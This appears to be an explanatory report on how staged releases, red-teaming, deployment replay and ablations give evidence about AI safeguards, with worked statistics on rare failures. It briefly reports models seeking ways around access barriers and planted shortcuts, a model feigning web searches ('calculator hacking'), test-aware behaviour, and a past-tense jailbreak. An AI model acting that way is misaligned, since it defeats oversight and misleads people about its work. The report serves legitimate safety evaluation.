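# How staged release and sandboxed trials generate evidence about AI safety measures

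## What counts as evidence that a safety measure works?

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (maker of Claude), add safety measures before releasing the models to the public. A safety measure, or *safeguard*, is anything a developer adds to a model or its surroundings to reduce harm. Most of the public evidence on whether a particular safeguard works comes from four activities.

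In a *staged release*, a developer opens a model to successively larger or less vetted groups of users and decides between stages whether to continue. A *sandbox* is a computing environment isolated from real systems, where a model can run code or send messages without outside effect. A *regulatory sandbox*, by contrast, is a limited trial of a product under a regulator's supervision. A *red-team trial* is an organised attempt, by people or programs, to make a system fail or to defeat its safeguards. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Developers usually publish evaluations in a *system card*, a document that describes a model's tests and safeguards at release.

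Most products combine several kinds of safeguard:

- Safety training changes the model itself. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company trained Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, to refuse more readily when a user looks high-risk.
- Filters check what goes in and out. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, describe a pair of *classifiers*, separate models that judge text: one rejects harmful requests, and the other reads request and answer together and blocks harmful answers.
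- Monitoring looks for bad behaviour during use. OpenAI runs a monitor whenever an outside customer has Astra operate tools.
- Access limits restrict who can use a model. An identity check that stops a banned user from opening a new account is one example.
- Isolation keeps a model away from systems it could damage. OpenAI tightened the isolation around Astra during internal development.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* also includes maintenance safeguards, which keep other safeguards effective over time. An example would be a routine for patching new jailbreaks.

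### Capability, propensity and the effect of a safeguard

A model that "passed its safety tests" may have been tested for any of three things: whether it can do something harmful when testers push it to its limit (*capability*), whether it tends to do so when nobody pushes it (*propensity*), or how much a safeguard changes either. Only the third kind of result is evidence about a safety measure.

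Grey and Segerie (2025) make a similar distinction in *Safety by Measurement*, a review of evaluation methods. They separate capability and propensity from *control*, meaning whether safety protocols hold when the model itself tries to get round them. Safeguards also have to hold against users, so their effect includes more than control.

The Astra system card shows how easy it is to confuse the questions. On a test of 156 questions about faulty laboratory procedures, Astra scored 48.4%, or 63.5% once OpenAI adjusted for refusals. The lower figure reflects both what the model knows and what it declines to discuss. In another test, OpenAI had models face a barrier, such as an access-denied error, and counted how often they looked for a way around it. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%, both at maximum reasoning effort and without the surrounding safeguards.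 Astra seems better behaved, but OpenAI had changed many parts of its training, from the data to the grading of answers, so we can't tell from this test which change caused the drop.

### Why the comparison matters

Suppose a developer sends 1,000 dangerous requests to each of two models, once with a filter off and once with it on, and counts the answers that would help someone do harm.

| | Filter off | Filter on | Harmful answers prevented |
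|---|---|---|---|
| Capable model | 300 (30%) | 20 (2%) | 280 |
| Weak model | 20 (2%) | 20 (2%) | 0 |

With the filter on, both models have a harm rate of 2%. A developer who published only that column would report the same success for a filter that prevented 93% of the harm and for one that prevented none. The weak model gave few harmful answers because it lacked the knowledge to give more. Its result doesn't prove that the filter is useless, since there was hardly anything to block.

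A model can have a low rate of bad outcomes before a safeguard is added because it already tends to behave well, not only because it lacks the ability to cause harm. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplace software, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, and counted outcomes such as unauthorised transactions and leaked data. The safeguard was a confirmation policy, which told the model when to stop and ask the user. With the policy, Sol's rate of bad outcomes fell from 18.8% to 8.0%, and Astra's fell from 3.4% to 3.0%. Anyone who saw only Astra's 3.0% might credit the policy, although the rate was almost as low without it.

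Detecting a difference as large as Sol's would take about 150 trials per condition, and detecting one as large as Astra's would take roughly 30,000, by the standard formula for comparing two proportions (5% significance, 80% power, independent trials). The results also come from a developer testing its own product, which is a reason for someone else to repeat the tests.

### The mitigation gap

*Pre- and post-mitigation evaluation* means testing a model before and after its safeguards are added. The "before" version is often a *helpful-only* model, which the developer has trained to answer every request. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI argued that companies rarely published both sets of results, and that either set alone can mislead. Testing only the unprotected model's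 capabilities doesn't show whether the safeguards hold. If developers test only whether the protected model refuses requests, they don't learn how much damage could follow once somebody defeats the safeguards by jailbreaking the model, training it further or stealing it.

The advice depends on both whether a model has dangerous capabilities and how reliably it refuses harmful requests. A model with dangerous capabilities and weak refusals needs stronger safeguards before any release. If a model with dangerous capabilities refuses reliably, the developer may be able to offer it through a controlled online service, provided that nobody can steal or retrain it. A model without dangerous capabilities may be safe to release even if it refuses unreliably, but its weak refusals are a warning about its successor.

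Bowen and colleagues illustrated this with four models from 2024. They had no access to the unprotected versions, so they estimated capability with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that were harmless enough for the models to answer. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests an attacker might send, kept the 39 that a classifier judged unsafe, and measured how often each model complied. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 showed similar knowledge, answering 70–75% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. GPT-4o complied with 50% of the unsafe requests, while o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with 10–15%.

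The contrast between GPT-4o and o1 shows why both knowledge and compliance should be tested, because a knowledge test alone would have rated the two models equally. The study is weak evidence of how well GPT-4o's safeguards work, however. With 39 questions, GPT-4o's 50% has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, although the gap from the other three models is too wide to be chance. More seriously, the study compared four different products. Measuring the effect of OpenAI's safeguards would require putting the same 39 requests to GPT-4o without them. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), the researchers' later summary, calls their risk thresholds (60% accuracy, 20% compliance) arbitrary and the exercise a proof of concept.

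At the time, their survey found both kinds of result only for OpenAI's o1. Anthropic reported on "low-refusal" versions without defining the term, Google reported only on protected models, and Meta wrote one sentence on chemical and biological risks.

At least two of these companies have since improved their reporting. OpenAI now gives helpful-only results for several biology tests on Astra, and SecureBio, an outside non-profit, examined a helpful-only version along with two safeguarded configurations. Anthropic (2026) tested helpful-only versions throughout the training of Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic also reported the cyber capability of Opus 4.8 "operating without safeguards". In July 2026 Anthropic reported one test of both the helpful-only and finished versions of Claude Opus 5. The helpful-only version fell well short of being able to run an online influence campaign by itself, and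 the finished model refused to try. The two results together are more informative than either alone, but they belong in the bottom row of the invented table because the refusals, even if genuine, may have had little harm to prevent.

There are still fewer results for whole systems than for models. OpenAI ran its main jailbreak tests on Astra without the production classifiers, and acknowledged that these tests measure one layer of protection. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report without formal peer review, finds no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work. It recommends separate results for each major form in which a company offers a model, since the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms.

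### The parts of a sound claim

A claim that a safeguard works needs a *comparison condition* (the same system without the safeguard, or with a different one), a threat model, an outcome that can be counted, enough trials, and a reason to expect the result to hold outside the test.

A *threat model* states who might cause which harm, and with what skill, access and effort. Clymer and colleagues, who study misuse by individuals, define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, and they count a project as an attempt only if it lasts more than two weeks. These definitions determine what it means for a safety measure to succeed, because a filter that makes such a novice give up may barely delay a well-funded laboratory.

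The outcome a test measures should have a known relation to the harm. Clymer and colleagues have graders score each answer from 0, for no help at all, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected model would give. They then plot the requests an attacker gets fulfilled against the hours spent, which shows how much effort the safeguard adds. Many published tests are vaguer. Of about 210 safety benchmarks reviewed in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), 38% explicitly base their definitions or measures on an established framework, a regulation or a societal standard.

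How many trials are enough depends on how rare the harm is. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works this out for a test in which nothing goes wrong. Suppose that the harm rate is either *p*, which is too high, or half of *p*, which is acceptable. After *n* independent prompts without one harmful answer, the odds in favour of the higher rate change by the factor

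[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]ⁿ

With *p* at 1%, 138 clean prompts halve the odds and 458 cut them to a tenth. By a more familiar criterion, 299 prompts are enough that a model with a true harm rate of 1% would have less than a 5% chance of a clean result. At 0.1%, 520 clean prompts, the size of the public test set AdvBench, multiply the odds by only 0.77. Below about 1.4 harmful answers per 100,000, even 100,000 clean prompts would not halve the odds. A clean result on a test of ordinary size can therefore be useful evidence about common harms, but it is almost no evidence about very rare ones. The formula is elementary probability, but it assumes that the prompts are independent, and fifty rewordings of one request are not fifty independent trials.

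### Internal and external validity

*Internal validity* is whether the safeguard caused the difference seen in the test. If a red team attacks the unprotected model in its first week and the protected one in its second, the result mixes the safeguard's effect with the attackers' extra practice or fatigue. The usual remedy is to assign attackers to the two versions at random. *External validity* is whether the same difference would appear with other users, other tasks or a later version of the model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) treats these as separate claims, and a well-run experiment can establish the first without the second.

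Researchers also use the term *construct validity*, which *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) defines as whether an evaluation measures the property it is meant to measure. A count of refusals, for instance, doesn't measure how many harms were prevented. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that a good assessment of *agents*, models that act through tools, has to test them in realistic scenarios rather than just ask them questions. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) uses "internal validity" for whether a score reflects an agent's real ability, which others would call construct validity.

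Safety tests look weakest on external validity. In the benchmark review, 68% of the tests consisted of isolated single exchanges, whereas real users can come back and try again. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between tests before release and performance in the world. For example, putting a harmful request into the past tense can be enough to get past safety training. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI planted tempting shortcuts in a set of very hard hacking exercises. Sol attacked the shortcuts in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none, but OpenAI cautioned that this does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real settings.

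Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, compare most current testing to a clinical trial, which a city planner cannot use to predict how a virus will spread through a particular school system. That requires something closer to epidemiology, the observation of many people in ordinary conditions. The analogy seems largely right, but observation makes it harder than in a trial to tell whether a safeguard caused an outcome, because people who encounter the safeguard in daily use may differ from those who do not.

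### From test results to a safety case

A single test rarely settles whether to release a model, so developers can assemble their evidence in a *safety case*. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety case as a documented, structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given context of operation. It consists of claims, the evidence for them, and the arguments that connect the two. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long written safety cases.

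A safety case need not contain any evidence about safeguards, because a developer can argue that the model could not do serious harm even without them. Bowen and colleagues discuss this as an objection to their own proposal, since a developer with one convincing argument might see no need for further tests. They answer that results on safeguards also help developers plan for later, more capable models.

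If a model is dangerous without safeguards, the argument that it is safe has to rest on those safeguards. Clymer and colleagues work through an example in which a hypothetical developer claims that its protected assistant does not pose a risk above a stated threshold. The developer first estimates how much harm novices would cause without the assistant, and then how much they would cause with an unprotected version. A red team measures how many hours the safeguards add to an attempt. The developer estimates the remaining risk by comparing those hours with an estimate of how long novices are willing to persist. If that risk exceeds the threshold, the developer does not release the assistant. The red team keeps working after release, and the developer must correct the system before the estimated risk exceeds the threshold.

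Several of these inputs are judgements. Some of the estimates come from a survey of experts, and the researchers acknowledge that the month the plan allows for corrections is an arbitrary placeholder. The argument also depends on the assumptions that the red team is more competent than the average novice, that its requests resemble those of real attackers, and that the model behaves in deployment as it did in the test. Lee and colleagues add a difficulty that older industries face less often. The supplier of a model may update it outside the control of the organisation that relies on it, and the evidence then describes a system no longer in use.

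## What can a staged release show that earlier tests cannot?

A staged release gives real users access to a model while the developer can still change its plans. These users try far more uses than testers do before release, including some that no tester would have thought of. OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 is an early, well-documented example.

### GPT-2, February to November 2019

GPT-2 was a language model that could continue a passage in coherent paragraphs. OpenAI trained it in four sizes, measured in *parameters*, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training. The company worried that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in email or flood social media with abuse. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, describe how OpenAI published the smallest version (124 million parameters)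 in February, then versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. Anyone could download each version, so the stages differed in the model's strength, not in who could use it.

Four partner institutions studied the larger versions of GPT-2 before their public release. At Cornell University, Kreps and McCain asked people to judge news stories the model had written. Readers found hand-picked stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time, compared with about 75% for the two largest versions, which was close to the figure for real *New York Times* articles. In a follow-up without hand-picking, going from 774 million to 1.5 billion parameters made less difference than the previous increase in size. This helped inform OpenAI's decision about releasing the largest version, because it suggested that the last stage would add less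 risk of this kind than the previous one had.

Results on detecting GPT-2's text were more mixed. A simple classifier could tell the smallest version's output from human writing with 88% accuracy and the largest version's with 74%, where guessing would score 50%. OpenAI later built a detector that was right about 95% of the time on the largest version. But a user could make the model's text harder to detect by training it further. One detector's accuracy fell from 83–85% on ordinary output to 76% on output from a model trained further on Amazon reviews.

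OpenAI also watched online forums with a history of spreading disinformation. Its staff saw people discuss misuse, though less by mid-May. They found a few explicit plans but no large-scale misuse. Solaiman and colleagues concluded there was "minimal evidence of misuse so far", but could not rule out misuse by states and other skilled groups, which don't plan in public. They also reported that several governments had experimented with the model.

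This evidence supports the conclusion that amateurs had not quickly adapted the smaller versions to cause harm, but it can't show that staging prevented any harm, since nobody knows how much misuse would have followed a full release in February. OpenAI also had only partial control over the pace of release, because students at Brown University built and published a similar model before the final stage.

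### Degrees of access

In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Solaiman placed release options on a six-level scale: fully closed, staged, hosted on the developer's servers, available through an *API* (a connection that lets other software send requests to the model), downloadable, and fully open. Staged release doesn't quite fit this scale, since a developer can use stages to move between the other levels.

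The term has also become vaguer since GPT-2. Stein-Perlman's forum post *Staged release* lists three things it might mean for models that stay on the developer's servers: releasing a weaker version first, admitting a small number of users first, or holding back features such as *fine-tuning* (further training by the customer).

The level of access affects how much a developer can learn. A developer that hosts a model on its own servers can log what users do, limit how fast they do it and withdraw access. Downloaded models are hard to track, which is why OpenAI had to look for misuse of GPT-2 in public forums. In a hosted stage, the developer can count both failures and uses, and use those counts to work out how rare a failure the stage could have found.

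### How many uses does it take to see a rare failure?

Suppose a model fails in a fraction *p* of its uses, and that the uses are independent. One use goes well with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* uses all go well with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For a failure that occurs once in 100,000 uses, this gives:

| Uses observed | Failures expected | Chance of at least one |
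|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 300,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

A test of 10,000 uses would miss this failure about nine times out of ten, while a stage of a million uses would almost certainly include it. A rate of one in *n* means one failure on average in *n* uses, but the chance of seeing at least one is 63%, as the third row shows, because some runs of that length contain two or three failures and others none.

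The same formula gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after *n* uses without a failure. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives a rate very close to 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the *rule of three*. Kaur's figure of 299 clean prompts for a harm rate of 1% is an example. After 10,000 clean uses, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, which would mean 30,000 failures a day in a product with 100 million daily uses. A million clean uses would lower that limit to 300 failures a day.

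These figures assume that somebody notices every failure. If a developer's monitoring catches only one failure in ten, a stage of a million uses is no better at revealing failures than 100,000 fully checked uses, and the chance of finding the one-in-100,000 failure drops from near certainty to 63%. As with Kaur's prompts, near-repeats add less evidence, so a thousand requests from one customer's automated system are weaker evidence than a thousand from unrelated users.

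A reviewer may not recognise a new kind of failure from one or two odd cases in a huge log. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues accounted for this when they searched about 700,000 real ChatGPT conversations for new forms of misbehaviour. They assumed that they would recognise a new type only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new types, with a 5% chance of missing any. Under those assumptions, the search could rule out new misbehaviour more common than about 0.003%, or one conversation in 35,000. For the same sample, the rule of three would give a limit of one in 233,000, which is nearly seven times lower.

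### Forecasting failures that are too rare to see

If developers could predict rare failures from small samples, they might not need a large release stage to find them. Jones, Tong and colleagues tried to make such predictions at Anthropic in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025).

Their method uses the fact that a language model generates text partly at random, so the same request can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. The researchers call a request's probability of producing the bad behaviour its *elicitation probability*. A request that looks safe after one try may have an elicitation probability of one in a million. Most of the danger in a large deployment comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities.

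The researchers estimate this probability for each request in a small sample, keep the ten highest values, and extrapolate from them. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one request in *n* exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that −log *Q*(*n*) will often shrink by a constant factor each time *n* grows tenfold. For example, suppose the top request in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the top request in 1,000 has 10⁻⁶. In base 10, −log *Q*(*n*) has shrunk from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75. Another tenfold step takes it to 4.5, and the next to about 3.4. The forecast is that the worst of 100,000 requests will produce a harmful answer roughly once in 2,400 tries, although the worst in the sample of 1,000 would do so only once in a million.

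To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of the requests to forecast the worst one among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for misuse forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to the whole sample, underestimated the worst case 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are the dangerous error here because they lead a developer to release something it should have held back.

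The forecasts were less accurate than those percentages suggest. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by far more, though most of the probabilities were tiny. In most tests, the researchers measured the chance of one fixed sentence, because measuring the chance of any harmful answer would have taken too much computation. In a smaller test that checked whether answers contained a telling keyword, they correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst request would succeed in more than half of attempts.

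The method assumes that the sampled requests resemble later ones and that attackers do not adapt to the model's answers. Both assumptions matter a great deal for staged release. Jones and colleagues acknowledge them and suggest drawing realistic requests from past usage or a small beta test. The method also requires the developer to name the bad behaviour in advance.

Later work has made the estimates easier to produce, but they still depend on who is asking. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) criticised the use of a fixed sentence and instead estimated the chance of any harmful answer. Their method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute force, but the tester must have the model's weights (its parameters). They also showed that a single try can miss harmful answers. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, was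 given one try at each of 313 harmful requests, it answered 1.6% of them. With 10,000 tries at each, it gave a harmful answer at least once for 74%. Innocent rewording made an even larger difference. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, a paraphrase raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, have since proposed another way to sample rare failures more efficiently. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers a scoring method that can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates. However, *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), which covers 12 models, reports that the estimates vary substantially with the distribution of prompts. Better sampling gives a more precise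 estimate for a chosen set of requests, but a developer learns mainly from having users which requests the public will send.

### Replaying old conversations

Williams and colleagues tested how far users' real conversations with an older model could stand in for a new release. They cut each conversation off after a user's message, had the new model write the next reply, and used the rate of bad replies to forecast the rate after release. Once the model was released, they applied the same measurements to real use. OpenAI wrote in June 2026, in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, that it had started to use the method before releases.

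The main test covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, a ChatGPT model from March 2026. The team revised its forecasts after the release but before any member had looked at the outcomes. Across three releases, there were 13 cases in which the rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by at least half. Replay predicted the direction of change in 12 of them, and OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did so in 7. But for GPT-5.4, replay did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's.

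Replay's prediction was furthest off for "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate in real use was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of the error to differences between their simulated environment and the real product. Calculator hacking had first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers later found that replay would have exposed it before that release.

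These results seem to support using replay first and staged release afterwards. Replay takes few resources, harms nobody and can reveal new behaviour. Staged release includes what replay has to imitate, such as working tools and people who respond to what the model has just done.

### Early users are not attackers

The largest gap in the evidence from a stage is usually that it excludes some kinds of users. Developers tend to admit customers they know, partners under contract or users who have passed an identity check. A million uses by such people may be a fair sample of the ordinary mistakes the public will experience, but for deliberate misuse the sample size is the number of serious attempts. If a million uses include 50 attempts to extract dangerous information and all 50 fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 6% by the rule of three. If vetting has kept out every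 attacker, the stage has not tested the safeguards against deliberate misuse.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) acknowledges that staged release may not reveal every use, and proposes that a neutral board choose who gets early access. A board could admit a wider range of people and reassure early users who fear losing access if they publish unflattering findings. But it would not recruit criminals, so a developer has to get evidence about determined attackers by paying people to imitate them.

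Some harms also appear only after the stage has ended. Someone who gets dangerous advice may act on it months later, and a fraud victim may never learn that a model wrote the message. Solaiman notes that harms after release can be difficult to trace to a particular system. A month without reported harms is therefore better evidence about failures visible in the conversation, such as a leaked password, than about consequences elsewhere.

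Conditions can also change during a release. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, although some of this variation came from OpenAI's changes to the product. A stage that lasts a week may therefore fall in a week when misbehaviour is unusually rare.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

A stage yields evidence only if someone records the outcomes, and that evidence is much easier to interpret if the developer has set a *stopping rule*, a decision made beforehand about which outcomes would halt the release. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that examples of misuse would affect the timing of GPT-2's release, but they gave no numerical threshold. They also described an urgent need for principled ways to make such decisions.

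A developer might decide that it can accept at most one failure in 100,000 uses. It could then plan a stage of a million uses, check every use, and expand access only if it finds four or fewer failures. If the true failure rate is at the limit, the stage should produce about ten failures, and the model has only a 3% chance of passing. If the true rate is a fifth of the limit, the model has about a 95% chance of passing. The developer can calculate both chances before the stage begins.

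Suppose the developer sets no rule, checks the results after every 100,000 uses, and expands the release as soon as one batch is clean. A model at the limit has a 37% chance of a clean batch each time, so the chance of at least one in ten batches is 99%. A bad model that would almost always have failed the earlier test would now almost always pass, even though the model and the users are the same.

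For a severe harm, the sensible threshold may be a single case. The developer should also decide beforehand what counts as failing the model's users, because a limit of four failures does little to constrain staff who can reclassify awkward cases after seeing the total.

### Is staged release superfluous if other safeguards are good?

Stein-Perlman doubts that staged release is as useful as its reputation suggests. He argues that most new models are only slightly more capable than those already available, so there is little need to smooth the transition. He also thinks staged release seems to add nothing if a developer already tests thoroughly for dangerous capabilities, leaves a margin for error, makes the model hard to jailbreak, and monitors both requests and fine-tuning data. But he says that no developer did all of this very well when he wrote, and that staging matters more where the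 other measures are weak. He tentatively advised developers to withhold fine-tuning and powerful *scaffolding* (software that lets a model plan and use tools) at first, or to give fuller access only to users they can trust or closely watch.

One commenter replied that users normally build the scaffolding themselves, so a developer would struggle to withhold it. Another thought that rate limits, monitoring and terms of service could briefly prevent some forms of scaffolding. This commenter agreed that a model no more capable than its predecessors does not need a staged release, but only if it also has no unpatched weaknesses that broader testing would find.

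That condition is the weak point in the argument, because a developer can wrongly believe its tests were thorough and needs some way to find out before everyone has access. OpenAI's prediction for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, even though the team was trying hard to predict real use and had data no outsider could match. Stein-Perlman's case against staged release is stronger when the purpose is to prevent misuse than when it is to check the developer's other work.

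Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued for releasing models in stages to gather evidence, in a passage that Willison quoted on his blog in April 2023. Brockman recommended "early and frequent contact with reality" to catch mistaken predictions. He suggested that a developer could release successive versions from a single training run, so that each increase in ability would be small.

Stein-Perlman also expected staging to matter more once small advances could enable catastrophic misuse. In 2026, developers released several models, including Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra, to limited groups first. *Proposal: The Glasswing Standard*, a forum post from that year, argues that Anthropic's version of this process should become standard.

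### Published weights

Good safeguards cannot replace staged release when a developer publishes a model's weights, even if they can for hosted models. Monitoring, rate limits and account bans depend on the model running on the developer's servers. Once people have their own copies, they can remove content filters, and the developer can no longer see what they do. If a serious problem appears a month later, the developer can warn people and fix the next model, but nobody can recall the existing copies.

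When a developer plans to publish a model's weights, a hosted stage beforehand is worth more than usual because it is the last point at which bad results can change that decision. It also gives less complete evidence than usual, because it shows how the model behaves with its safeguards on, and some people who download the model will remove them. However many early users behave well, the developer also needs to test versions that testers have deliberately stripped of safeguards and trained for harmful tasks.

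The stage also has to remain under the developer's control. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later. According to Solaiman, the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release began.

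## How can one tell that the safeguard made the difference?

A staged release can show how often a protected model fails, but not how often it would have failed without the protection. To find that out, a developer needs a comparison condition. Several designs provide one, but the weaker ones leave many other explanations for a change in the failure rate, such as a different mix of users or an unrelated update in the same week.

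### Before and after

The simplest design compares the failure rate before and after a safeguard is added. *Safety Nudges* (2026) describes a small study of this kind, on a software extension that warns people about questionable chatbot answers. In the first week, the extension assessed the answers participants received but showed no warnings. In the second week, it showed them. If participants trusted chatbots less by the end, the cause may have been the warnings, the opening survey's questions about the risks of AI, or knowing for two weeks that researchers were recording their chats. Leaving the warnings off for half the participants in the second week would have helped separate these causes.

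OpenAI has made before-and-after comparisons on a more serious problem. On 3 October 2025 it updated ChatGPT's default model, a version of GPT-5, to respond better to users in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that replies falling short of the company's guidelines became 65–80% less common. The size of the reduction depends on how one measures it:

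| | Real conversations | Difficult test cases | Clinicians' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | GPT-5 of August 2025 | GPT-5 of August 2025 | GPT-4o |
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 89% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 80% | 94% | 42% |

OpenAI published the share of replies to the test cases that met its guidelines. For psychosis and mania, that share rose from 27% to 92%, so failures fell by 89%, from 73% to 8%.

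According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), language models graded the test cases, which the company had built around situations in which its existing models did not yet respond well. Choosing cases this way makes the older model look worse than it was. Suppose two models each fail on a tenth of all cases, but on different ones. A test made only of the first model's failures would score the first at 0% and the second at 100%. The addendum reports gains of 65 and 47 percentage points on the two tests that OpenAI wrote for this update, and changes of no more than 13 points in the other eleven categories. Part of the larger gains must be real, since these were among the problems OpenAI was trying to fix, but these figures don't show how much.

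The clinicians' ratings were made without automated grading. Psychiatrists and psychologists rated more than 1,800 replies and agreed with each other 71–77% of the time, compared with 50% for two people tossing coins. They belonged to a network assembled by OpenAI, whose members also wrote ideal replies and advised the company on its approach. The baseline for their ratings was GPT-4o, which is older than the August GPT-5, so the percentages in their column don't measure the same change as those in the other two.

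The figures from real conversations are the closest to what users experienced, but the events are very rare. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.05% showed signs of suicidal thinking, and warned that small differences in measurement could change its numbers a lot. Around the same time, it also widened access to crisis hotlines, sent some sensitive conversations to safer models and added reminders to take breaks, so those measures may account for part of the 65%. Another part may be ordinary fluctuation of the kind Williams and colleagues found while a single model was in use. The update probably did help, because three measurements with different weaknesses all moved in the same direction, but the size of its effect remains uncertain.

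A later update is harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into the next. In internal tests across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, safe replies improved by 39% on suicide and self-harm and by 52% on harm to others. OpenAI gave no starting rates, so a 39% improvement could mean that safe replies rose from 10% to 14% of the total, or from 70% to 97%. To check for side effects, the company also compared ordinary replies written with and without the summaries, and found that users had no meaningful preference.

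A before-and-after comparison rarely requires delaying a safeguard, because the developer can use records from before it existed. It would be wrong to hold back a finished suicide-prevention measure just to collect a cleaner baseline.

### Running a safeguard silently

In a *shadow deployment*, a safeguard runs on real conversations and records what it would have blocked, without blocking anything. The developer can then compare those records with what happened in the same conversations.

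This is especially useful for counting false alarms. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter catches every harmful one but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million conversations, it would flag 100 that are harmful and about 10,000 that are harmless. A developer would want to know that before the filter starts blocking people.

Counting the misses takes more work, because reviewers have to read conversations that the filter passed. In *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (2025), a pilot with real users, classifiers flagged 76 of 7,493 sessions as possible crises, and clinicians confirmed that the system had escalated all 76 correctly. Reviewers also checked a random 1,200 sessions for missed crises and found none. By the rule of three, the rate of misses could be as high as 0.25%, or about 18 sessions in the whole pilot, so the classifiers may have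 caught anywhere from about four in five crises to all of them. These classifiers were live, but the same check would work for a silent one.

A silent filter can't show how people would have reacted to it. A user whose request is refused may rephrase it, split it into innocent-looking parts or go to another company's model, so the number of requests a filter would have blocked probably overstates the harm it would prevent. The replay method of Williams and colleagues has a similar limitation, because it generates only the next reply in an old conversation. Replay also needs an accurate copy of the product, while a silent filter runs on live traffic. The researchers estimated that a perfect copy would have reduced the largest error in their GPT-5.4 forecasts from a factor of 21 to about 2.5.

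Running the safeguard silently becomes an ethical problem when it detects an emergency. If it flags a message from someone who is planning suicide, the developer has that information but has designed the trial so that nobody acts on it. Shadow deployment is acceptable for such messages only if people review the urgent ones quickly and respond.

### Switching off one safeguard at a time

An *ablation* removes one part of a system and measures what changes. Researchers can usually run the same test case with a safeguard on and off, since withholding it there harms nobody. *EmoAgent* (2025) describes a safeguard for chatbot characters that might upset vulnerable users. Without the safeguard, 9.4% of simulated patients in one setting and 4.2% in another had clearly worse depression scores after talking to the character. With the safeguard on, none did in either setting. Simulation is useful here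 because a real patient can't have the same conversation twice, but the result depends on how closely the simulated patients resemble people.

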